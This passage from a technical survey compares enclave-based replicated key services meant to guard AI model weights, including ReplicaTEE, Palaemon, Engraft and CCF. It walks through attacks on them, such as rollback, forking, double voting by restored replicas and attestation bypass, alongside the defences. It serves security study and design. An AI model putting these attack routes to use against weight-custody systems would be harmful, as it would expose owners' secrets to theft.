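In this research, a "Byzantine" replica with an enclave is less dangerous than the term usually implies. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host but not the enclave. The attacker can delay, replay and reorder messages and call the enclave's functions with any input, but can't read its secrets, forge its signatures or make it run different code. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues similarly assume that an enclave may crash but will never give a false result.

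This threat model describes a cloud administrator with software control fairly well, but it doesn't cover an attacker who breaks the enclave itself. Wen and colleagues exclude side channels and *transient-execution attacks*, which exploit instructions that a processor starts and then abandons. They also exclude rollback and cloned-enclave attacks, arguing that other mechanisms can deal with both without changing the quorums. A designer still has to add those mechanisms, because a rolled-back counter can certify a second message with a number it has already used.

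The group with nine enclaves tolerates four hostile hosts, but one broken enclave may be enough to split it, because two quorums of five may have only one enclave in common. An attacker who has extracted that enclave's signing key and can delay messages between the other eight machines can use the key to vote for one policy with four of them and for a different policy with the other four. Seven machines running MinBFT have the same weakness.

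By contrast, the older limit of two malicious machines out of seven doesn't depend on enclaves, so it holds even if the attacker completely controls both machines, including any keys inside them. An owner who doubts that enclaves will withstand a determined attacker should therefore count on tolerating only two compromised machines, not three.

### The dispute over smaller groups

Researchers disagree about whether it is wise to use enclaves to reduce the number of machines a protocol needs. Gupta and colleagues argue that protocols with 2*f* + 1 replicas "place too much trust in trusted components", and they make three criticisms. Bessani and colleagues reply to each. Both groups have a stake in the dispute, since Gupta and colleagues propose protocols of their own and several of the researchers who wrote the reply helped design MinBFT or Hybster, two of the protocols criticized.

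#### Clients that never get an answer

Gupta and colleagues describe how malicious replicas can leave a client waiting. In a group of seven, suppose that a malicious leader, two other malicious replicas and one honest replica approve a request, which gives it the four votes it needs. The malicious replicas then send nothing to the client or to the other three honest replicas, and a slow network delays the first honest replica's messages to those three. The client needs four matching replies but gets only one. The three replicas left out vote to replace the leader, but that also takes four votes. The client may have to wait until the replicas next synchronize their records at a *checkpoint*.

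For a key service, this could mean that the owner removes a flawed enclave version and gets no confirmation. Worse, three honest replicas would still have the old policy.

Bessani and colleagues accept that the problem is real and point out that it also affects some protocols with 3*f* + 1 replicas. They propose that each replica forward proof of a decision to the others. Gupta and colleagues had considered a similar fix and warned that it could significantly reduce throughput. Bessani and colleagues calculate that if the replicas handle requests in batches of 500, the fix adds 2 percent more messages when *f* is 10 and 5 percent when *f* is 30. The increase in data can be much larger, at 89 percent for small requests when *f* is 30. A key service with seven or ten replicas and little traffic could easily handle the extra load, so this criticism seems to be a reason to fix the protocols rather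 than abandon them.

#### Counters that go backwards

Gupta and colleagues also object that many of these protocols rely on SGX, which doesn't protect stored state against rollback. If a malicious leader can reset its counter, it can certify two different requests with the same number, and honest replicas may carry out both. Hardware counters that resist rollback take tens of milliseconds per use.

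Bessani and colleagues answer that Hybster never writes its counter to disk. The group treats an enclave that stops as failed and carries on without it. For planned restarts, they suggest that an administrator save the enclave's state beforehand, check the new enclave's attestation and reinstall the state.

This answer is less convincing for a key service than for an ordinary database. If the key exists only in memory, a power failure that stops every replica destroys it. The restart procedure also relies on the administrator to reinstall the latest state, but administrators are among the people the service is supposed to guard against, and one who kept an older copy might reinstall that instead. Bessani and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet solved recovery and membership changes for this kind of system.

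#### Speed and the cost of extra machines

The third criticism is that a counter forces replicas to handle requests one at a time. If a replica certifies request 8 before request 7 arrives, its counter can't go back to certify 7. Bessani and colleagues respond that replicas can start one request before finishing the previous one, or divide the work among several counters. In Hybster's tests, separate enclaves on four processor cores certified more than a million messages per second.

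Gupta and colleagues' FlexiTrust protocols go back to 3*f* + 1 replicas and use a trusted counter only at the leader. Any two quorums then share an honest replica, so the other replicas don't need counters. In tests with up to 97 replicas, FlexiTrust handled up to 185 percent more requests than the smaller-group protocols. Bessani and colleagues attribute this result to how the researchers built and tested the systems. By their analysis, the leader in a larger group must send about 50 percent more data.

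Bessani and colleagues also find a possible gap in FlexiTrust. A leader can create new counters, and the FlexiTrust paper doesn't fully explain how replicas agree on which counter is current. A malicious leader might use two counters to give different requests the same number. The published description leaves out too much detail for Bessani and colleagues to call this a proven flaw.

For a key service, speed matters less than the number of independent machines the owner can find. Tolerating three malicious replicas takes seven machines under one approach and ten under the other. The three extra machines may be hard to find if each machine must have a different operator and run different software. They do give some protection against faulty counters, because any two groups large enough to approve a request share at least one honest replica, which can refuse to approve a second request with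 the same number.

### NxBFT and operators who mostly behave

In *Not eXactly Byzantine*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) gain speed by assuming that operators are less hostile. Their protocol, NxBFT, tolerates failures in fewer than half of its replicas. They assume that operators don't attack their own enclaves or tamper with the application, and that the network is reliable enough during setup and recovery. Enclaves can fail only by crashing. Because the operators run the application honestly, a client needs a reply from only one replica.

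NxBFT has no leader, so every replica can propose requests. With 40 replicas in one data centre, it handled 178,000 operations per second, compared with 11,000 for MinBFT. With delays typical of a worldwide network, it handled 20,000, compared with 9,000 for MinBFT. However, NxBFT reached decisions more slowly. With those delays, it took about 1.7 seconds between decisions, compared with 0.14 seconds for MinBFT. When the researchers crashed three of ten replicas in turn, NxBFT's performance barely changed, while MinBFT stalled for several seconds after losing its leader. These results support Bessani and colleagues' position on parallel work, and Leinweber and Hartenstein explicitly agree with them.

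Recovery is more fragile because NxBFT requires every replica to take part each time, so a single operator who refuses can block it indefinitely. A replica that crashes needs a new signing key, and the others must agree on exactly which messages it sent before the crash. One honest replica may be the only one that received the last message and may already have acted on it, so a majority that decided without that replica could contradict it. The initial setup also requires every replica. In tests, recovery took between 0.3 and 8.6 seconds.

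Leinweber and Hartenstein have in mind closely regulated organizations, such as transport companies that share a ticketing system, where clients can see manipulation and have it corrected. A key service for model weights fits that description poorly. The operators may be the people the owner is trying to keep out, and nobody can undo the release of a key once a thief has used it to copy the weights.

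## ReplicaTEE and Palaemon: enclave key services designed for malicious parties

Two published systems for releasing secrets to enclaves are designed for settings where some parties are malicious. ReplicaTEE, from NEC Laboratories Europe, keeps its records on replicated storage that tolerates malicious machines, but a single owner sets the policy for each application. Palaemon, developed mainly at TU Dresden and the University of Neuchâtel, lets several people or organizations control a policy together, but it runs as a single enclave. Both were designed for general secrets, such as passwords and web-server keys, although one company has used Palaemon to protect machine-learning models.

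### Why ReplicaTEE's owners can go offline

In the simplest arrangement, the owner checks each enclave's attestation and sends that enclave the key. *ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) points out that this doesn't suit the cloud, where a provider adds copies of a program when demand rises and removes them when it falls. The owner would have to stay online to approve every new copy. Giving the provider the secrets instead would defeat the purpose of using enclaves.

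ReplicaTEE hands the owner's job to a provisioning service that runs in its own enclaves. The owner checks this service's attestation once, then gives it the application's secret key, the fingerprint of the approved program and a limit on how many copies may run at the same time. The owner can then go offline. The provider still decides when to add or remove copies, but the service checks each new copy before sending it the key.

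The limit protects against *forking attacks*, in which someone runs several copies of an enclave and gives them different inputs. Soriente and colleagues give the example of a login service that allows three password guesses per account. An attacker who could start 100 separate copies would get 300 guesses.

Soriente, Karame and colleagues explain in *Seamless Provisioning and Decommissioning of Trusted Execution Environment-based Applications in the Cloud* that a single provisioning enclave would not be enough. No new copies could start while it was down, and an attacker could fork the provisioning service to get around the limit on copies. Running a full agreement protocol inside the provisioning enclaves would solve both problems, but the extra code would make an exploitable flaw more likely.

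The designers therefore keep the records in a separate storage service that runs MinBFT, which uses trusted counters to tolerate *f* malicious replicas out of 2*f* + 1. Only 339 lines of the storage code run inside an enclave. By comparison, an implementation of Paxos, a protocol for crash faults, has about 4,000 lines.

The provisioning enclaves are organized more simply. One acts as master and does the work, and another takes over if the master stops responding. They don't run an agreement protocol among themselves, so two may act as master at once.

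### One enclave from launch to removal

For each application, the storage service holds the limit, the approved fingerprint, the secret key and a list of enclaves. The provisioning enclaves encrypt these records with keys derived from a *group key* that they all share. A new application enclave goes through five steps:

1. The provider starts the enclave and asks the master to approve it.
2. The master checks the attestation against the approved fingerprint, agrees on a session key with the enclave and records it as "attested".
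3. The master counts the enclaves already running. If the count is below the limit, it sends the new enclave the application's key and the end time of its *lease*, the period during which it may run. The master then records the enclave as "running".
4. When the lease is about to end, the master renews it.
5. If the provider asks to remove the enclave, the master records it as "to be deleted" but keeps counting it as running until the lease ends. The enclave must then stop, and the master deletes its entry.

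The master waits in the last step because it can't tell whether the provider has stopped the enclave. A hostile administrator could report a removal, keep the enclave running and block all messages to it. If the count went down immediately, the administrator could repeat this to collect extra copies.

The records also make it safe to repeat a step. If the master fails after sending the key but before recording the enclave as running, its successor finds the old entry and sends the key again. Only that enclave can read the message, so no one else learns the key. Two masters acting at once would also repeat the step without harm.

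Like renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest, leases need a clock that the host can't change. ReplicaTEE used SGX's trusted time service, but Intel says that enclaves on server hardware don't have this service, and the company has also removed it from all Linux platforms. According to Intel, some cloud providers use a remote time source instead, which an enclave reaches through ordinary software on the host, so a hostile administrator might be able to delay the replies.

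### What each compromise exposes in ReplicaTEE

An attacker who controls up to *f* storage replicas can't falsify the records, and can't read them because they are encrypted. With more than *f*, the attacker could show the provisioning enclaves outdated records and get around the limit on copies, but the application's key would still be encrypted. Soriente and colleagues rely on the enclaves to protect the secrets and on the storage threshold to protect against forking.

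The designers argue that storage machines are harder to compromise than other machines because customers can't run code on them. This is a reasonable argument about malware, but it hardly applies to an administrator who has access to all of them. The provider also sets up the storage service. Briongos and colleagues, including two of ReplicaTEE's designers, later warned that some defences against forking are themselves vulnerable to cloning during setup unless another trusted party is involved.

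ReplicaTEE assumes an attacker can control any number of the cloud hosts that run applications or management software. These hosts can stop enclaves and delay messages, but they can't read the key. The limit on copies may be easier to get around if an application seals its key to disk. Briongos and colleagues note that every copy of an SGX enclave on the same machine can unseal the same data. A host could therefore start copies that unseal the key without contacting the provisioning service.

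**A stakeholder.** The person who uploads an application already has its key, and nobody else has to approve the policy. The provisioning service accepts policies from anyone and relies on the provider to check who the sender is. The paper doesn't describe how an owner would change the approved fingerprint, for example to retire a version with a known flaw.

Breaking into an application enclave exposes that application's key. Breaking into a provisioning enclave is much worse, because every provisioning enclave holds in memory the group key, which can decrypt every application's stored secrets. ReplicaTEE assumes that nobody can break into an enclave, and it does not consider side channels.

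The group key also creates a recovery problem. The paper says a crashed provisioning enclave can recover the group key from storage, but the stored data is encrypted with keys derived from that same group key. A surviving enclave could presumably pass the key on, but the paper doesn't explain what would happen if all the enclaves stopped at once.

### How fast ReplicaTEE releases keys

Soriente and colleagues tested ReplicaTEE on a local network, running the storage on up to five servers and all the provisioning enclaves on one other machine. With three storage servers, which tolerate one malicious replica, the system could set up 85 enclaves per second, and each took about 270 milliseconds. With five servers, which tolerate two, the rate fell to 75 per second and the delay hardly changed.

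At this scale, releasing a key took about 270 milliseconds, of which attestation took about 260 and updating the replicated records took only 10. Renewing a lease or recording a removal took less than a millisecond.

The tests favoured ReplicaTEE because they left out malicious replicas and the time needed to contact Intel's attestation service, which ReplicaTEE used for every new enclave. The researchers argued that malicious replicas wouldn't affect performance, because the protocol needs only *f* + 1 matching replies. This seems too optimistic when the faulty replica is the storage leader, since Leinweber and Hartenstein later found that MinBFT stalled for several seconds after losing its leader.

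### How Palaemon holds secrets and policies

Gregor, Ozga and colleagues designed Palaemon, described in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), partly for two companies that didn't fully trust each other. One sold machine-learning software, and the other used it to train models on private data. The software company wanted to hide its code from the customer, and the customer wanted to hide its data and finished models from the software company. Both also needed protection from the cloud provider. The software company also wanted to limit how many models the customer could train, a limit the customer might have evaded by restoring old files.

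Palaemon keeps secrets in an encrypted database inside an SGX enclave. Each application has a policy that lists the approved program fingerprints, the machines the program may run on and the secrets it may receive. When an application starts, Palaemon checks its attestation against the policy and, if they match, sends it those secrets. Palaemon can also generate a secret itself, so that no person has to know it.

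A policy can include the key to the application's encrypted files and a *tag*, a single fingerprint of all those files. The tag is particularly important for programs in languages such as Python, because the enclave's own fingerprint may identify only the interpreter, which is the same for every Python program. The tag identifies the program the interpreter is supposed to run.

The cloud provider can operate Palaemon for its customers, who check its attestation before they store anything. Gregor and colleagues say that Palaemon has no settings that could weaken its protection of secrets, so customers know how it will behave if its fingerprint matches. Customers can also rely on a certificate service in another enclave, which certifies approved versions of Palaemon. The list of approved versions is part of the certificate service's code, and several stakeholders have to approve any new version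 of that code.

### How several stakeholders approve a policy change

Each Palaemon policy can specify a *policy board* and how many of its members must approve a request. When someone asks to create, read, change or delete the policy, Palaemon contacts each member's approval service and counts the answers. For an existing policy, the requester also needs the private key that the policy's creator used. A board member can be a person or a program that checks something specific, such as the source code behind a new fingerprint.

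If at most *f* members are malicious, *f* + 1 approvals guarantee that at least one honest member agreed. A board of five that may include two malicious members needs three approvals, which the three honest members can provide on their own. Gregor and colleagues require only that *f* be smaller than the size of the board. But if three of the five might be malicious, a change would need four approvals, and the two honest members could not pass one without the approval of malicious members.

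One enclave counts every vote, so board members can't equivocate and the board doesn't need the 3*f* + 1 members that a group of ordinary replicas would need.

Gregor and colleagues count careless members as faulty along with dishonest ones. This is sensible, because an honest member's approval doesn't help if they never examined the change.

According to Gregor and colleagues, every member usually has to approve a change. A board can also give some members a veto. Both rules make it harder to approve a malicious program, but they let one member block an urgent change. For example, if the owner found a flaw in an approved enclave, one dishonest member could refuse to remove the enclave's fingerprint from the policy, and Palaemon would continue to release the key to that enclave.

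The current version of the service is part of SCONE, the software platform on which Palaemon was built. Its board members vote by signing changes, much as members do in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. One example in SCONE's documentation requires signatures from at least two of three voters and from both members who hold vetoes. Another adds an owner who can overrule everyone else, which would make that owner's signing key as valuable to a thief as a single administrator's account. The voting rules don't apply to reading a policy, but readers don't see secrets that the service generated.

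### How Palaemon detects rollback

Palaemon uses the file tag to detect when someone has replaced an application's files with older versions. The application sends Palaemon a new tag whenever it closes a file, synchronizes its files or exits. When it restarts, its files must match the latest tag. In strict mode, an application that didn't send a tag when it exited can't restart until the board approves a policy update.

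An attacker could also try to roll back Palaemon's own database to restore old tags and policies. To prevent this, Palaemon starts only if the version number in the database matches a monotonic hardware counter. Suppose both are at 7. Palaemon raises the counter to 8 when it starts, but changes the database to 8 only when it shuts down properly. If an administrator later restores the old database, its 7 doesn't match the counter's 8, so Palaemon won't start. The same check prevents two copies from running with the same identity.

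This method uses the slow hardware counter only once per start. In Gregor and colleagues' tests, the SGX counter reached 13 updates per second, while a counter in a file protected by Palaemon was about 100,000 times faster.

Palaemon shares the usual drawback of monotonic counters, that a crash looks like an attack. After a power failure, the database is still at 7 and the counter is at 8, so Palaemon won't restart. Gregor and colleagues expect operators to use backup power and to switch to another instance after an unplanned failure. They leave guaranteeing both availability and rollback protection to later work.

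SCONE now partly addresses this with its *CAS Backup Controller*, which registers backups on other machines in a cluster so that the service can restart on one of them. The operator still has to back up the database separately. A restored backup may contain an old policy, so the operator also needs a way to tell whether the backup is current.

The hardware counter belonged to the same set of services as ReplicaTEE's trusted clock, so SGX servers lack it too. Intel says some cloud providers instead use counters in a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. These chips are slow and wear out after many updates, but this should matter less to Palaemon because it rarely updates the counter.

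### What each compromise exposes in Palaemon

Palaemon doesn't replicate its database. Gregor and colleagues argue that correctness doesn't require replication, because attestation proves that the one enclave runs the right code. An attacker who controls the disk can't read the database or successfully replace it with an old version, but could stop the service by deleting it.

If a policy change needs approval from *f* + 1 of the stakeholders on the board, up to *f* malicious stakeholders can't make one, but *f* + 1 could approve a program that copies out the key. The board can also protect the owner from its own administrator, who could no longer gain access through the simple policy edit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

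According to SCONE, neither a machine's administrators nor the people who run the service can read the service's keys or policies. They can still switch the service off. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) later showed that a hostile cloud host could get around the attestation check and obtain an application's secrets from SCONE's service, without breaking the processor's protections or changing the policy.

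The attack worked because attestation doesn't cover what an enclave loads after it starts, the same gap that Confidential AI ran into with Kubernetes. A host could choose its own settings when starting an approved Python enclave, and the service couldn't tell that enclave apart from the owner's. Policy boards don't prevent this, since the approved fingerprint is correct.

The solution gives each enclave a unique token that becomes part of its fingerprint. The service accepts each token only once, and the enclave accepts settings only from the intended service. The solution slowed a simple Python program by about 1 percent and a PyTorch training run by about 13 percent.

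An attacker who can read the memory of Palaemon's enclave can presumably get the secrets of every application in its database. Palaemon's designers leave side channels out of their analysis but expect researchers to find new attacks on enclaves. They plan to update Palaemon and shut down vulnerable instances quickly, which would limit further losses.

### What bears on model weights

Gregor and colleagues describe a company that uses Palaemon to protect machine learning models that convert handwritten documents into digital data. The company encrypts its models and Python code, its customers encrypt their images, and Palaemon gives the keys only to the approved program. Processing an image took 1,202 milliseconds on average, compared with 323 without protection. The company considered this acceptable, but a slowdown of 3.7 times would be expensive for a large language model. The result may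 not apply to such a model, because it comes from SGX, which protects programs on the main processor. Neither Palaemon nor ReplicaTEE was tested with a protected graphics processor.

The speed of key release is less of a concern, because a key's size doesn't depend on the model's. Palaemon could attest and start about 90 small programs per second. Each attestation took about 15 milliseconds, while attestation through Intel's service took 280 milliseconds or more. Approvals from board members on another continent took up to 1.36 seconds, which is short compared with the time a person needs to review a change.

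ReplicaTEE's limit on copies would help an owner who wants to control how many machines run a model. It would do less to prevent theft, since a thief needs only one enclave to leak the weights, and leases can't recall weights that have been copied. ReplicaTEE's records also don't provide the lasting log of key releases that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, because the master deletes an enclave's entry after removing the enclave.

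Palaemon's most useful property for protecting model weights is probably that it can generate a key that no employee knows and release it only under a policy that no employee can change alone.

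## Engraft: why a crash-tolerant protocol inside enclaves is not enough

ReplicaTEE keeps most of the agreement protocol outside its enclaves to limit the amount of trusted code. Other systems run the whole protocol inside enclaves, which also keeps the replicated data secret. Their designers reason that an intact enclave can't send false messages, and that the worst a hostile host can do is cut off its communication, which looks the same as a crash. They therefore expect an ordinary crash-tolerant protocol to be enough.

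Wang and colleagues found this assumption in several systems, including Signal's key recovery system and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework. The designers of Avocado, a data store, said that enclaves allowed them "to model Byzantine behavior as a normal crash fault". In 2022 Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on Raft, a widely used crash-tolerant protocol, and found that Raft fails inside enclaves without further protection. They then built Engraft, a version of Raft that adds that protection.

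Wang and colleagues assume that a hostile operator controls at most *f* of a group's 2*f* + 1 machines, and that every enclave stays intact, even on those machines. They leave out attacks that leak an enclave's memory because, they argue, Intel's patches and careful programming can deal with them.

### What a Raft replica has to remember

One Raft replica acts as leader. A client sends a change to the leader, which adds it as a numbered entry to its log and copies it to the other replicas, called followers. Once a majority of replicas have stored the entry, it is *committed*, and the leader carries it out and replies to the client. In a key service, an entry might remove a flawed enclave version from the approved list.

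The leader also sends regular "heartbeat" messages. A follower that stops receiving them stands for election. It starts a new *term* (a numbered period of leadership), votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each replica may vote only once per term, so two candidates can't both win a majority. A replica also refuses to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A committed entry therefore survives a change of leader, because any majority that elects a leader includes at least one replica that stored it.

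Both voting rules depend on what replicas remember, so each replica saves its current term, vote and log to disk and reads them back after a crash. Raft relies on the disk returning whatever the replica last wrote, but a hostile host can return an older copy.

### What model checking found

Wang and colleagues used a *model checker*, a program that explores possible sequences of events in a formal description of a system and reports any that break a stated rule. They added 17 kinds of interference to a description of Raft, six involving saved files and eleven involving messages. They checked four safety rules, such as having only one leader per term, in groups of three replicas with one hostile host and groups of five replicas with two hostile hosts.

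The model checker found attacks for eight of the 17, five involving files and three involving messages. Encrypting the files and authenticating the messages prevents five of the eight, because those attacks require the host to alter or invent data. Encryption doesn't prevent the other three, which roll back the term, the voting record or the log.

Finding no attack for the other nine is weaker evidence, because Raft's terms and logs can grow without limit and no search can cover every case. The researchers stopped each search at 20 billion states. They prove Engraft's safety separately, in a longer version of their paper.

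### How a forgotten vote or entry breaks agreement

Suppose five replicas, A to E, hold an election and only E has a hostile host. A and B are both candidates in the same term. E votes for A, which wins with the votes of A, C and E. The host then crashes E and restores the file from before the vote. E votes again, for B, which wins with the votes of B, D and E.

The group now has two leaders in one term. Raft identifies an entry by its term and its position in the log, so the leaders can commit different entries that Raft treats as the same one. One might remove a flawed enclave version while the other makes an unrelated change. A single hostile host can cause this, although the group was supposed to tolerate two.

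Restoring an old log can erase a change that the owner believes is final. The model checker found an attack in which replica 1, the leader, copies an entry to replicas 2 and 3. Three of the five replicas now store the entry, so it is committed. The host then crashes replica 1 and restores an old log that lacks the entry. Replica 5, which never received the entry, stands for election. Replicas 2 and 3 refuse to vote for it because their logs are newer, but it wins with its own vote and those of replicas 1 and 4. It then overwrites the entry on replicas 2 and 3. If the entry had removed an enclave version, the service would have confirmed the removal to the owner and later put the version back.

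### How control of timing stops progress

A hostile operator can also interfere with elections by dropping messages. In another attack that the model checker found, replicas 1 and 2 of five have hostile hosts. Replica 1 is the leader, and its host withholds heartbeats from replicas 2, 3 and 4. All three try to become leader, but replica 2's host drops the requests for support from 3 and 4, so only replica 2 can gather three supporters. Replica 2's host later does the same to return the leadership to replica 1, so a replica with an honest host never leads.

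A leader with a hostile host can keep sending heartbeats while the host blocks requests from particular clients. For a key service, this may be worse than an outage. The operator could let enclaves request keys while blocking the owner's connection, so that the owner can't remove a flawed enclave version.

In Engraft, a client that gets no answer from the leader sends its request to every replica. The followers forward the request to the leader and start a timer. Because the leader's code is intact, its host can only let the leader process the request or keep it silent, and a silent leader loses the leadership once *f* + 1 followers time out. Engraft's enclaves read the time from their hosts, but a hostile host can distort only its own replica's timer.

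### A store spread across the enclaves

To stop rollback, Engraft uses a small store called TIKS, which exists only in the memory of the group's enclaves. Each replica keeps two records there, one with its current term and vote and the other with a fingerprint of its whole log. The log itself is too large for the store, so it stays encrypted on the replica's own disk.

A replica updates a record in two rounds. It first sends the new version to the other replicas and waits for *f* of them to store it. It then asks those *f* replicas to confirm that they still have it, and continues only when they do.

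The second round addresses a weakness in simpler designs, where a restarted replica just copies the most up-to-date replica it can reach. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that this isn't safe. Suppose a client sends a new record to replicas A, B and C. A acknowledges the record, then crashes and loses it. A recovers by copying from B and C, which haven't received the record yet, so it comes back with the old version. B then receives the record and acknowledges it. The client has counted two acknowledgements out of three, but only B has the record, and anyone who later reads from A and C will miss it. In Engraft, A would fail to confirm the record in the second round. The paper also reports safety bugs in some earlier designs for recoverable storage, so recovery procedures need as much scrutiny as normal operation.

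After a crash, an Engraft replica collects *f* + 1 copies of the store and takes the newest version of each record. At least one of those copies must be current, because *f* + 1 replicas held the latest version and any two groups of that size overlap. The replica then compares its log with the stored fingerprint. If they don't match, the host has supplied the wrong file.

Wang and colleagues preferred this approach to hardware counters, which SGX servers lack. A separate security chip would add hardware and software that the owner has to trust. TIKS also avoids the usual confusion between a crash and a rollback for the term and vote, because it stores the record itself instead of just a version number.

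Engraft has no way to change which machines belong to the group. That is a serious gap for a key service that has to last for years, since the owner will eventually need to replace broken machines.

### What the protection costs

With three replicas in one data centre, Engraft handled 33,000 requests per second, compared with 218,000 for the same Raft software without protection. With 31 replicas, the figures were 5,300 and 91,000. The relative gap grows because the number of messages TIKS needs rises with the square of the number of replicas.

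Wang and colleagues also measured each part of the cost, using five replicas spread over three data centres:

| Version | Requests per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full Engraft | 17,369 | 106 ms |
| With a cost-free simulated counter instead of TIKS | 30,179 | 42 ms |
| Also without log encryption | 31,509 | 42 ms |
| Also outside enclaves | 76,817 | 30 ms |

Running inside enclaves caused most of the loss in throughput, and TIKS caused most of the extra delay. Neither should matter much to a key service.

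These tests covered only normal operation, without crashes or elections, so the evidence that Engraft withstands attack comes from its proofs. Those proofs also assume that the enclave's software has no exploitable flaws, which is a bigger assumption for Engraft than for MinBFT because Engraft runs a complete Raft implementation inside the enclave.

### Counting the replicas that may have forgotten

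Engraft repairs a replica's memory before the replica rejoins the protocol. In *RR*, Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues instead let replicas return with old data and consult enough replicas that the old data can't override newer data. In their restart-rollback (RR) fault model, a replica may crash and come back with an old state, but otherwise follows its program. After a restart, it marks its replies as "suspicious" until it has checked its state against other replicas. The host can't remove the mark, because the enclave can always detect that it has just run its start-up code.

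The owner sets two limits in advance. *M* is the largest number of replicas that an attacker might roll back, and *F* is the largest number that might be unreachable at once. If *s* is the number of suspicious replies, the smallest workable sizes are:

- replicas in the group: max(*M*, *F*) + *F* + 1
- replicas that must store a change: max(*M*, *F*) + 1
- replicas that must answer a query: *F* + min(*s*, *M*) + 1

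Dinis and colleagues tested a setup where one organization ran four of the seven replicas, with *M* = 4 and *F* = 2. Five replicas must store each change. If no replica has restarted recently, a query needs three replies, and at least one of those replicas has the latest change because 5 + 3 − 7 = 1. If one reply is suspicious, the query needs four replies, because at least two of those four replicas received the change and at most one of them has lost it. If four or more replies are suspicious, all seven replicas must reply.

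The organization with four of the seven replicas could therefore roll back all four without undoing a change, whereas Engraft with seven machines tolerates only three hostile hosts. But the organization could still block every new change by switching off its four replicas, while the other three could still answer queries. In a key service, it couldn't restore a removed enclave version, but it could prevent the next removal while the service kept releasing keys.

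Keshavarzi and colleagues worked out how many replicas are needed to guarantee availability as well, at least for a service that only reads and writes stored values. Suppose that *k* replicas may be faulty, that attackers may roll back *r* of those, and that *b* honest replicas may restart. The group then needs at least 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1 replicas. Seven replicas can tolerate three rolled-back ones only if no honest replica restarts. If even one does, they can tolerate only two, the same as for fully malicious replicas. With fewer replicas than the formula requires, the method may stop answering, but any answer it gives is still correct.

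Dinis and colleagues adapted their version of Paxos to the RR model by changing only 24 of its roughly 3,000 lines of code and adding 28. The modified version handled about 65,000 updates per second, the same as the original, while PBFT, a well-known protocol for Byzantine faults, reached 20,000.

### Recipe: restarting as a new replica

A third option is to discard all of a restarted replica's old state. *Recipe* (Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that adapts crash-tolerant protocols to run on hostile hosts without changing their core logic, and applies it to Raft, Chain Replication, ABD and AllConcur.

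Recipe's enclaves authenticate and number every message, so a host can't alter a message or replay an old one. A restarted replica must pass attestation again. It then receives a new identity and copies the current data from the other replicas, so its host gains nothing by restoring an old file.

Attestation goes through a central service, which also runs in enclaves. An operator who shuts that service down can stop replicas from rejoining. Giantsidi and colleagues exclude attacks on availability from their analysis, including the selective blocking that Engraft addresses. They used automated proofs to check that replicas accept messages only from attested senders, in the right order and never twice. The properties they list don't include that the group keeps a committed change while its members restart.

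The converted protocols handled 5 to 24 times as many operations as an implementation of PBFT, depending on the protocol and the mix of reads and writes. They were also up to 5.9 times faster than Damysus, a protocol that uses enclaves, even though Damysus ran in a simulation mode that avoids much of the overhead of real enclaves. The converted protocols were still 2 to 15 times slower than their unprotected originals, and also encrypting the data roughly halved their throughput. These figures come from a fast local network with three machines running Recipe, so they are weak evidence of how a group spread over several cloud providers would perform.

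### How long a replica takes to return

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, compare these approaches and propose a combination. Two of Engraft's designers worked on the paper. The researchers built versions of each approach on the same Raft software and restarted 10 of 21 replicas, each with 5 gigabytes of log:

| Approach | What a restarted replica does | Time to return |
|---|---|---|
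| No rollback protection | Reloads its files | 6.2 seconds |
| Trusted counter, as in Engraft | Checks its files against the counter | 6.3 seconds |
| New member, as in Recipe | Copies all the data from other replicas | 117 seconds |
| Recovery from other replicas' memory | Copies missing data, then sits out two terms | 24.5 seconds plus two terms |
| Chimera | Checks its vote against a counter and recovers its log with help from the group | 6.4 seconds |

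Chimera uses the counter only for the term and vote, which rarely change. The counter and the term always go up together, so a replica that crashes between raising the counter and saving its file can still work out the current term. It may already have voted in that term, so it doesn't vote until the next one. This removes the usual choice between refusing to start and accepting old data.

Copying everything, the slowest approach, may suit a key service well. It took 117 seconds because the log was so large, but a list of approved enclaves and a few keys would be very small. The harder requirement is that enough of the existing group must still be running to admit the new member.

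Chimera's main speed improvement is less suitable. It saves log entries to disk in the background, after the group has agreed on them, and relies on other replicas to keep entries that haven't reached the disk. Liu and colleagues assume that a majority of replicas keep working, but if every replica lost power at once, the group could presumably lose an enclave removal it had just confirmed.

### Keeping an old policy from coming back

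TEEMS is probably the published system closest to a replicated key service. Dinis and colleagues built it on the RR model to protect files in ordinary cloud storage. TEEMS replicas keep each file's encryption key, latest version and access policy. Each policy change raises an epoch number. If that number changes during a request, the service checks the request again under the new policy.

TEEMS also restricts quick reads of the policy. A quick read requires identical answers from enough replicas, and the service abandons it if any of those replicas has accepted a policy change but not yet applied it. Once the owner receives confirmation of a change, no later request can succeed under the old policy.

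Both reads and changes need protection. Giantsidi and colleagues, for example, let replicas in their version of AllConcur answer reads from their own copies, which is faster but can return old data. A key service that worked this way could keep releasing the key to a removed enclave version until every replica caught up, even if nobody had rolled anything back.

Chu and colleagues observe that replication turns a rollback attack into a denial of service, which a customer can notice and take up with the provider. An owner of model weights would usually prefer an outage to a theft, but that preference is harder to maintain after a power failure stops every replica. Engraft would lose its in-memory store. The RR design keeps its state on disk, but in the seven-replica example all seven would have to answer before anyone could be sure of the current policy. If one machine never came back, the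 owner would have to choose between leaving the weights locked and accepting a policy that might be out of date.

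## Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework: separating operators from governors

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for building replicated services inside enclaves. Operators provide the machines, and a separate group called the *consortium* votes on which code may run, which machines may join and when to reopen the service after a disaster. If an outage stops most of a key service's replicas, the consortium, rather than the operators, decides whether to accept a surviving copy of the records that may be out of date. Microsoft Research's article *CCF* describes Azure Confidential Ledger, which keeps tamper-protected audit logs, as the first generally available managed service built on the framework.

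### Operators, members and users

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes three roles. Operators, such as a cloud provider, start and stop the replicas. Members of the consortium govern the service. Users send requests to the service. In a key service, an enclave requesting a key would be a user.

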